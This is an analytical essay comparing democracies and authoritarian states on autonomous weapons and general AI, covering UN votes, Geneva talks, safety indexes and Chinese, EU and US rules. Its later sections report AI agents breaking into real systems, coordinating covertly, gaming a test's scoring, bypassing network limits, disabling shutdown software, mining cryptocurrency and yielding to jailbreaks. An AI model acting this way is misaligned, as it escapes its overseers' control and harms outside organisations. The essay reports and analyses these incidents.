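In the 1970s the Pentagon set out to build conventional weapons that almost never missed. Soviet officers called these weapons and the sensors that found their targets "reconnaissance strike complexes", and they wanted their own. According to Work, the Soviets intended to automate theirs completely, and he gave this as his reason for expecting authoritarian regimes to do the same today.

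One plan from one country is weak evidence. Soviet officers may also have wanted automation for its speed, since a column of tanks can move on while several headquarters discuss it. And Soviet leaders decided against full automation for nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s they considered a system that would launch the country's missiles by itself if an American strike killed the leadership, but the version that entered service in 1985, known as Perimeter, left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

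Work seems to have been more concerned with incompetent soldiers than disloyal ones. He expected skilled people who had grown up in a democracy to beat people from an authoritarian regime who had the same technology. He also thought competition might eventually push such regimes to allow their soldiers more initiative. His speech promoted the Pentagon's plan to regain its military lead through AI and autonomy, and he expected the 2017 budget to include $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations.

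### Soldiers who refuse

Disloyal soldiers give a ruler a stronger motive to acquire autonomous weapons, which don't mutiny, defect or refuse to fire on a crowd unless somebody reprograms them. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison, and the army cleared the streets without him. That December the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell after his army changed sides. In June 2023 a column of Wagner mercenaries, who had been fighting for Russia in Ukraine, drove most of the way to Moscow before turning back.

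In a March 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, the military ethicist Heather Roff considered what this could mean for repression at home. She started from a theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others, that leaders stay in power by rewarding the people whose support they need. Generals and police chiefs want money and status, and may desert a leader who stops providing them. A ruler who linked autonomous weapons to face recognition and records of people's movements could terrorise his opponents with far fewer helpers, and might even frighten those who remained into supporting him. Governments that could not develop such weapons could buy them, if necessary on the black market.

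One objection to Roff's argument is that every government needs a bureaucracy, and bureaucrats want rewards too. Roff replied that all past systems of terror relied on fickle human beings, so history is a poor guide to one that doesn't. Another objection is that people eventually rise up against constant terror. She replied that they may or may not, depending on the ruler's money and technology. A commenter on the post suggested a less futuristic version, in which police robots still need remote operators. In that version, a government would need fewer operators than riot police, and a handful of armed loyalists could watch them all in a few buildings.

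Ten years later this is still a forecast, with no well-documented case of a government using autonomous weapons against a crowd. The AI that closed states have bought for use at home is mostly for surveillance, and police officers still make the arrests. In July 2016, however, American police in Dallas killed a gunman by fitting an explosive to a bomb disposal robot and steering it to him by remote control.

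The political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote about the Dallas case that month. CNAS's *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), which introduces his essay, warns that people who discuss only wealthy democracies may miss important trends. Horowitz saw a motive for autocrats, who could fight and police with fewer people whose loyalty they doubt, as well as for democracies, which could put fewer of their own soldiers in danger.

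### Why a ruler might distrust the machines

Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the party. The Chinese Communist Party still controls its army by placing political officers alongside commanders and by investigating and promoting both. In October 2025 it expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. A unit of drones would not need political officers, because drones have no political opinions to monitor.

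A ruler also has to consider who could give the machines orders. A general who plots a coup today must persuade thousands of soldiers, any of whom might refuse or inform on him. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, whereas machines would have obeyed whoever held the codes. Disobedient soldiers therefore protect a ruler from his generals as well as the public from the ruler, and full automation would remove both protections. It would also give new power to programmers and foreign hackers.

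Chinese military writers disagree about how much decision-making to hand to machines. Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, predicted in 2016 that battles would become too fast for the human brain and that commanders would have to leave most decisions to machines. Chinese military newspapers have also complained for years about the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their orders, make a decision, deploy troops or deal with surprises, which is the kind of distrust that Work described. But a 2025 article in the army's newspaper argued that machines should carry out human plans, not replace human decisions. Sam Bresnick, an American researcher at CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found many authors who doubted that military AI was reliable enough or feared that it would escalate a crisis.

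Enthusiasts for autonomous weapons usually cite speed or poor officers. They could hardly publish the suggestion that the party fears its own troops, so their silence about loyalty is only weak evidence that it isn't a motive. But an army that wanted machines mainly to replace soldiers who might disobey would probably not let its newspaper publish so many arguments for human command.

### Why democracies want them too

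Elected leaders lose votes when soldiers die. According to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*, war planners hope autonomous weapons will keep soldiers out of danger and make decisions faster than people can. The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021) reports that Japan, the United States, Australia, South Korea, India, Israel and Russia opposed talks on a binding treaty, and gives the same two advantages as background. All of these countries except Russia were democracies.

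The wish to spare soldiers explains why a country buys drones but not why it would let the drones choose their own targets, since a pilot who steers a drone from another continent is already safe. Armies have two other reasons to take the targeting decision away from the pilot, and neither depends on the form of government.

The first is jamming, which cuts the radio link that a remotely piloted drone needs. A drone that loses its link is useless unless it can finish the attack alone. Work reported in 2015 that Russian units were already bringing down Ukrainian drones by jamming their satellite signals. Drones now account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, so both armies work hard to jam them and to get around jamming.

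The other is speed. Work insisted that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, then made an exception for attacks that come too fast for a human to respond to. His example was Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where each incoming rocket will land and does not intercept those that will fall on empty ground.

On a battlefield, jamming and the speed of combat give democracies and dictatorships the same reasons to use autonomous weapons. Distrust of soldiers should matter most at home, where a government faces its own citizens and its radios are not jammed. So Work's hypothesis, which was about war, is more plausible for riot control.

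### The dignity objection and its critics

The case against autonomous weapons as an insult to human dignity has roughly three steps:

1. Anyone who decides to kill a person owes it to that person to recognise that a human life is at stake and to weigh the reasons for sparing it.
2. A machine can compare a shape or a movement with its data, but it cannot recognise a life as valuable or feel any reluctance to end it.
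3. So a machine that decides to kill wrongs its victim, even if he is a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic wrote in a 2021 briefing paper, quoted by The Seattle Times, that robots "cannot understand the inherent worth of human life". Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, says in KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026) that using an algorithm to decide who lives or dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology."

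Critics usually dispute the first step. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates does not recognise anyone either, yet most people do not think shells violate dignity in a way that rifles don't. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has argued that the victim of an autonomous weapon suffers no greater indignity than the victim of a bomber crew. A defender of the argument can reply that the gunner decided to attack that place at that moment, while someone who releases an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack, or when. This reply is stronger for a drone that searches a city for a week than for one that searches a single trench for ten minutes.

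Other critics compare machines with real soldiers. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that robots might treat civilians better because they feel neither fear nor a desire for revenge. A frightened 19-year-old who shoots a villager at a checkpoint shows little recognition of the villager's worth either. If machines did kill fewer innocent people, a government that rejected them for the sake of dignity would have to justify the additional deaths to the victims' families.

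Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, has advised campaigners not to rest their case on dignity alone, partly because people mean so many things by the word. The Red Cross doesn't rely on dignity alone either. It wants governments to ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weapons that target people directly, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Even a dictator could want to ban unpredictable weapons, since they might hit his own troops. The case for banning weapons that target people depends much more on dignity, and such a ban would not affect Iron Dome, which targets rockets.

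### Attacking a target and recommending one

People often use "killer robot" for both autonomous weapons and systems that only recommend targets to a human, such as Israel's Lavender. Many people then mistakenly use evidence about one to draw conclusions about the other.

In the largest documented uses of AI in war, the software recommended targets. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* cites a Washington Post report that Claude, the model at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, helped the US military identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. People approved the strikes, but the boundary between recommending and attacking depends on how much checking those people do. Israeli analysts reportedly spent only seconds checking each name Lavender produced, so they added very little to the software's recommendations even though they formally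 made the decisions.

Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", even as the Pentagon puts AI into more of its weapons. A government can therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons while defining the term so that none of its own weapons qualify.

### American policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. By late September the Pentagon had not published a new version, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

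Political pressure favours fewer limits. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that Trump's 2025 national security strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

An audit suggests that even the Pentagon's existing guidelines have limited force. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches these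 principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most of the officials had taken at least first steps towards following the principles. Still, the auditors were able to ask the questions and publish the answers, which no outside body does for the Chinese or Russian army.

### What China would ban

When China came out in 2018 for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, its position paper listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

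- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- They act without human control throughout the whole task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what humans expect.

Few armies would want a weapon like this. A drone that picked out its own human targets but returned to base on command would lack the third characteristic, and one that attacked only people with rifles would lack the fourth. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under the ban, China has offered to give up something hardly anyone plans to build. In 2022 China also distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which humans can suspend at any time.

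The ban China proposed would also not cover development. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed 40 countries that wanted new international law on these weapons and marked China's support "on use only". Chinese companies meanwhile sell in this market. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said some of them were advertising drones that could carry out lethal strikes with full autonomy. An advertisement does not prove that a drone can do this, and Esper had reasons to stress the threat. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the lack of documented Chinese use in battle is weak evidence of restraint.

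### Battlefield use by Russia, Ukraine and Israel

Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough and that each state should decide for itself how humans control its weapons. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of its general staff, said that a fully robotic unit might soon conduct operations independently, according to Work. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but Ukraine had captured examples to examine.

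Ukraine faces the same jamming and has adopted similar methods. On many of its drones, a pilot picks the target on a screen and software steers the last few hundred metres, so the attack can succeed even if the link fails. Some Ukrainian manufacturers have claimed more autonomy than this. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, says both armies have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting "and even attack". But the news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators while people still decide whether to strike.

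Israel has the longest record of making autonomous weapons. Since the 1990s it has made one of the first, the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area, detects enemy radar signals and dives at their source without human approval. It targets equipment, but it may also kill the radar's crew. Israel, a democracy, sold the Harpy to several countries, including China, long before people worried that illiberal states would be the first to develop autonomous weapons.

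It is hard to say how often machines have killed people without any human control. UN investigators reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone may have done so in Libya the year before. In November 2026, activists said that such drones had already struck in some conflicts but were not yet widely used, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. That same week, KIOS described humans as still controlling the drones in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, though very remotely. Outsiders can rarely tell the difference, because a drone that chose its own target leaves much the same wreckage as one that a pilot steered.

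### How states vote

A committee of the UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. On 29 October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to Excélsior, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained. The 2023 resolution was milder. It stressed the urgency of the problem and asked for a report, and a UN press release lists the votes.

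| State | Vote in 2023 | Vote in October 2026 | Position in Geneva, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against | Wanted non-binding guidelines |
| Israel | Abstained | Against | Reluctant to accept binding rules |
| Russia | Against | Against | Opposed binding rules and delayed the talks |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Open to a new protocol |
| Iran | Abstained | Abstained | Open to a new protocol |

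India, the world's largest democracy, also voted against the 2023 resolution. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* notes that only Russia, Belarus and North Korea were opposed in 2024. The United States switched its vote from yes to no after a change of president. Its constitution stayed the same, so regime type cannot explain the switch. The stronger wording of 2026 may explain part of it.

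Democracies have also opposed other limits on military AI. In December 2025 the United States and Israel voted with Russia, North Korea and Burundi against a resolution on military AI in general, while China neither opposed it nor abstained, according to a United Nations record. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that Britain, France and the United States voted that autumn against a Mexican resolution on the risks of putting AI into the command of nuclear weapons, which called for human control over such systems. All three governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and they say they do.

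### The Geneva talks of 2026

The committee's votes are not binding. Governments discuss actual rules in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

A group of government experts finished a draft there early on 5 September. It describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with that law. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that some states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the text. The draft lost its references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability and the ability to trace how a system reached a decision.

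The Washington Post, as summarised by IANS, adds that American and Russian diplomats spent almost 15 hours on these changes, after officials had switched off the cameras and asked campaigners to leave. The diplomats also removed a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The requirement would have covered systems like Lavender as well as autonomous weapons. Xinhua reported all of this to Chinese readers with evident interest but did not mention China's position.

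The decisive conference opened on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to begin negotiating a rule book. The United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that it also objected to the European Union and civil society groups attending as observers. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had acted in bad faith, while the Americans had sought a text everyone could accept. The American delegation mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control that week, but it would not commit to a treaty.

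Early on 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise. A group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. The conference chose a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations had refused to accept that word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, while one campaigner called it a "nothing burger".

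The Guardian also reported that China and Iran supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one, while Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. This contradicts the usual view that liberal states are the more restrained ones. RBC-Ukraine and Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* repeat the Guardian's account, relying on it as their source, so they do not confirm it independently.

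Most of the report is credible given the countries' earlier positions. Japan opposed binding negotiations in 2021, and at the same conference China said it was not against binding measures once states agreed on definitions. France's position is more complicated than the report suggests. HeadTopics describes France as seeking a mixture of binding and non-binding rules, and in October it joined 50 countries in calling human control over the use of force urgent.

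Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China maintains a calculated ambiguity by supporting a binding treaty only "when conditions have matured". China also knows that Russia and the United States will probably block a treaty, so it can appear reasonable without accepting limits. If a treaty did emerge, China's definition of autonomous weapons might exempt its own.

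### Regime type and the gap between votes and practice

Regime type predicts these positions poorly. Two elected governments and three dictatorships opposed the October resolution. In 2021 the states that wanted new law included Cuba, Egypt and Nicaragua alongside Austria, Chile and New Zealand. A better guide is whether a state makes these weapons or expects to need them. That explains why the United States, Russia and Israel vote together, and why Japan and South Korea, which have dangerous neighbours, are wary of a treaty. Ukraine is an exception, because it uses more drones than almost any other country but told the conference it was open to a new protocol.

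The campaign for a treaty does give the claim some support. All seven countries that proposed immediate negotiations hold competitive elections, and the pressure groups that supported them could not work freely in Beijing or Moscow. But none of the seven is a leading producer of autonomous weapons, so they were asking others to give up more than they would themselves.

A vote is also a weak guide to what an army does. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and a few months later the United States voted for that year's resolution. The programme was therefore under way before the United States began voting against such resolutions. Likewise, a Chinese vote in favour would not show what China's laboratories are building. Voting yes in 2026 was easy for most of the 163 states that did so, because they had no such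 weapons to give up.

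## General AI and the conduct of its developers

Private companies are doing most of the work towards general AI in both China and the United States. Whether the claim holds for general AI therefore depends on how these companies behave and whether anyone could stop them.

### Who is trying to build general AI

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets the goal of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised "personal superintelligence" in 2025. Chinese executives talk in much the same way. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company was pursuing general AI. In 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said general AI was only a beginning and superintelligence was the final goal. Z.ai, a Beijing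 company formerly called Zhipu, has long used a slogan about making machines think like people.

The Chinese government seems more interested in putting AI to use than in building general AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country's AI work should be oriented towards applications. The State Council's plan of that August set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach 90 per cent of their potential users by 2030, but no comparable target for general AI.

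But the Chinese government also backs general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to its development, and a month later the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. Some public money goes to research that copies the brain instead of enlarging language models. The national AI plan of 2017 listed brain-inspired computing among its priorities, and the China Brain Project, which began in 2021 with a reported budget of about 5 billion yuan, funds such computing alongside work on brain disease. Zhu Songchun left the University of California in 2020 to lead the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He doubts that ever more data will produce general AI. In January 2024 his team presented Tong Tong, a simulated small child that sets itself tasks.

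The US government has a similar mixture of aims. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but many of its policies concern data centres and the use of AI by businesses and government offices. Neither government has objected in principle to machines that match human ability. If the Chinese government's preference for practical uses slows work on general AI in China, the reasons will be economic rather than ethical.

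### How nine developers scored

The latest comparison of companies from both countries is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire, and sorted it under 37 headings in six areas. Seven experts, including the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi, then graded the companies in the areas they knew. The institute converted the grades to numbers between 0 and 4.3 and averaged them.

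| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D |
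| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The five American-owned companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, which gives the claim some support. But Mistral, from a liberal democracy with some of the world's strictest AI laws, came last, and Elon Musk's xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those two also beat Meta on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, incidents and military work. No company did well on existential safety, which concerns the control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

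Anthropic had the best score but still drew criticism for its military work. News reports had linked its model Claude to an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children at a school in Iran. Amodei said in June that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not break Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

The index relies mainly on information that companies publish, which the institute cannot verify. Companies also score better on it for taking some positions that the institute campaigns for. One of the 37 headings, for example, is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The institute tried to be fair to Chinese companies by giving the experts a summary of Chinese law in each area. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered the questionnaire, but the American company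 xAI and the French company Mistral also failed to answer it.

### Written promises to stop

A safety framework is a company's public statement of which dangerous abilities it will look for in a new model and what it will do if it finds them. The strictest response is to stop development. All five American-owned companies in the index have published frameworks, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not.

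American companies have weakened these promises. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers. At xAI, nobody has clear authority to act if a model crosses a danger threshold. A framework that lets executives proceed after a bad test result restrains them little more than no framework would.

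Some developers in illiberal states have written frameworks too. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is his country's national security adviser, published one in February 2025. G42 depends on American chips, so it had good reason to reassure the American government. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the Chinese state supports, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" at which a developer should suspend deployment or development. Zhipu, a Chinese company, and Mistral, a French one, both promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish frameworks, but neither had done so two years later.

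### Testing by companies and outsiders

Chinese providers must test public chatbots before launch, but mostly for forbidden or harmful content. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the dangers of the most advanced AI, such as a model that helps build weapons or escapes control.

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, searched for published safety tests of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm found results for 31 models, only nine of which had them available by the day of release. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes the firm's strict method. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model, and it did not apply a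 main model's result to that model's other sizes. A company that tested its flagship and then released it in six sizes would therefore score one out of six. The leading American companies normally publish safety results with each flagship, but nobody seems to have counted American releases in the same way, so the figure cannot measure the gap between the countries.

American companies' testing also has large gaps. The index's reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and that hardly any had obtained a fully independent review of their safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using one model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

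In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems in hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI's method gives each model an ability score and each problem a difficulty score. The higher a model's ability is relative to a problem's difficulty, the more likely the model is to solve it, with an even chance when the two are equal. CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, then checks when an American model first reached the Chinese model's ability.

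CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given problem. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched models only two months old. CAISI works for a rival government, but it settled on its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

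That evaluation measured ability but not safety. An earlier one, in 2025, measured both, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in security and performance. When CAISI's testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek has since replaced those models.

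The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the newest government test, of a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. British and American officials let Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended network by itself. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The test does not show whose safeguards are better, because the testers had switched off those of the American models to measure their full ability.

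Independent testing also exists inside China. A Chinese AI-safety group was able to publish unflattering results about DeepSeek, one of the country's most celebrated companies. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that the group had found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in its predecessors. But the model could still disable software meant to shut it down, and it followed deceptive instructions during long tasks.

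### China's ethics review

In April 2026 ten Chinese government bodies issued trial measures on AI ethics review, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates in full. They apply to research and development in China that may put human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development at risk. A project to build general AI would almost certainly meet that description. Unlike the rules on what chatbots may say, the measures also cover models that a company never offers to the public.

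A review has up to five stages:

1. The head of the project applies to the organisation's own ethics committee. The application describes the algorithms, data, funding and expected uses, and includes an assessment of the risks and a plan for emergencies. An organisation without a suitable committee must hire an outside service centre.
2. At least five members meet, including specialists in technology, ethics and law. They consider whether the benefits justify the risks, whether users can intervene in the system, and whether it is fair, transparent, traceable and respectful of privacy.
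3. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, but only to the same committee.
4. For three kinds of project, experts chosen by the authorities check an approval before it becomes final.
5. The committee reviews the project again at least once a year, or every six months if it needed the expert check. It may suspend or end the work if the risks change.

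The expert check applies to human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, to models that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, and to highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk. The concern with mobilising people appears to be about political control. The introduction to CSET's translation of the earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says that committees must confirm that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the party-led social order. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) adds an economic purpose, the "high-quality development" of the industry.

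This power to halt research is weaker in practice than on paper, because a company mostly reviews itself. A Chinese ethics board could do little against He Jiankui, who forged its approval. AI services that already go through registration or approval may skip the expert check if that process covers ethics, which could exempt many chatbots. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes that the measures create no penalties of their own. None of the ten issuing bodies is military, so the army's laboratories probably fall outside the system.

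China's industry ministry organised a trial of AI ethics reviews in selected cities from June to November 2026, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. There seems to be no public case yet of a review committee stopping an AI project.

Chinese officials take loss of control over AI seriously, at least in writing. In September 2026 a national standards committee under the internet regulator published a new version of its non-binding AI safety framework. Arab48 reports that it warns of models that acquire resources without permission, deceive their testers and hide what they can do.

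### European and American laws

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, when a company puts them on the European market. Providers must document how they built a model and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn.

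California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Legislators first passed a version that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits.

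Chinese ethics committees can refuse a project before it starts. No official can do this under the California or New York laws, which require companies to publish their own rules so that journalists, customers and prosecutors can hold them to those rules. Chinese organisations register their committees and high-risk projects on a government platform and send annual reports to officials. This could work as well as publicity if the officials are diligent, but nobody outside the government can check whether they are.

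Washington can also act without an AI law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5, a new public model, within days of its release. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The government cited national security, which makes this a prudential restraint.

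### Agents that entered real systems

The most serious known failures to control AI in 2026 happened at American companies. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. METR, an American research group that examined the incident, reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

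On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model placed malicious software in a public code library, and the software ran on 15 systems. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of hacking skill and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a network restriction during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training and use of its most capable models with tools. It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

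OpenAI has also published a series of reports on misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites two from September, one about agents that wrote to a software store without permission and one about agents that communicated through temporary file-hosting sites.

No known law or court order required these pauses. The companies paused largely to protect themselves, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, although they also had outsiders to protect. Openness did not depend only on the companies' goodwill, because a victim that can speak publicly makes it much harder for a developer to keep such an incident quiet. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

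The nearest Chinese counterpart is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper about an AI agent called ROME. In it, a team working with Alibaba describes an alarm from the company's firewall. During training by trial and error, the agent had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address. Because the connection started from inside, it could bypass defences against incoming traffic. The agent had also used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The team concluded that current models are "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". The index's reviewers credited Alibaba with handling the problem properly.

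The team disclosed this candidly, but only in one subsection of a long paper, and did not report any victim outside the company. No Chinese developer is known to have published a full incident report like those on Hugging Face or to have announced a pause in training.

### Regime type and other causes

Several things besides the political system could explain why Chinese developers promise and publish less.

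Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips. Liang said in 2024 that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was a problem for DeepSeek, but that money never had been. A company short of chips may well prioritize training over safety tests. It also has fewer chips to spare for experiments with a thousand agents at once, so it may have had fewer chances to learn what happens when such an experiment goes wrong.

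Chinese developers are also some months behind. Less capable models are usually less dangerous, so their makers have less reason to decide in advance when to stop. But this is a poor excuse by now, because Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, when the best models in the world were far weaker than V4 Pro.

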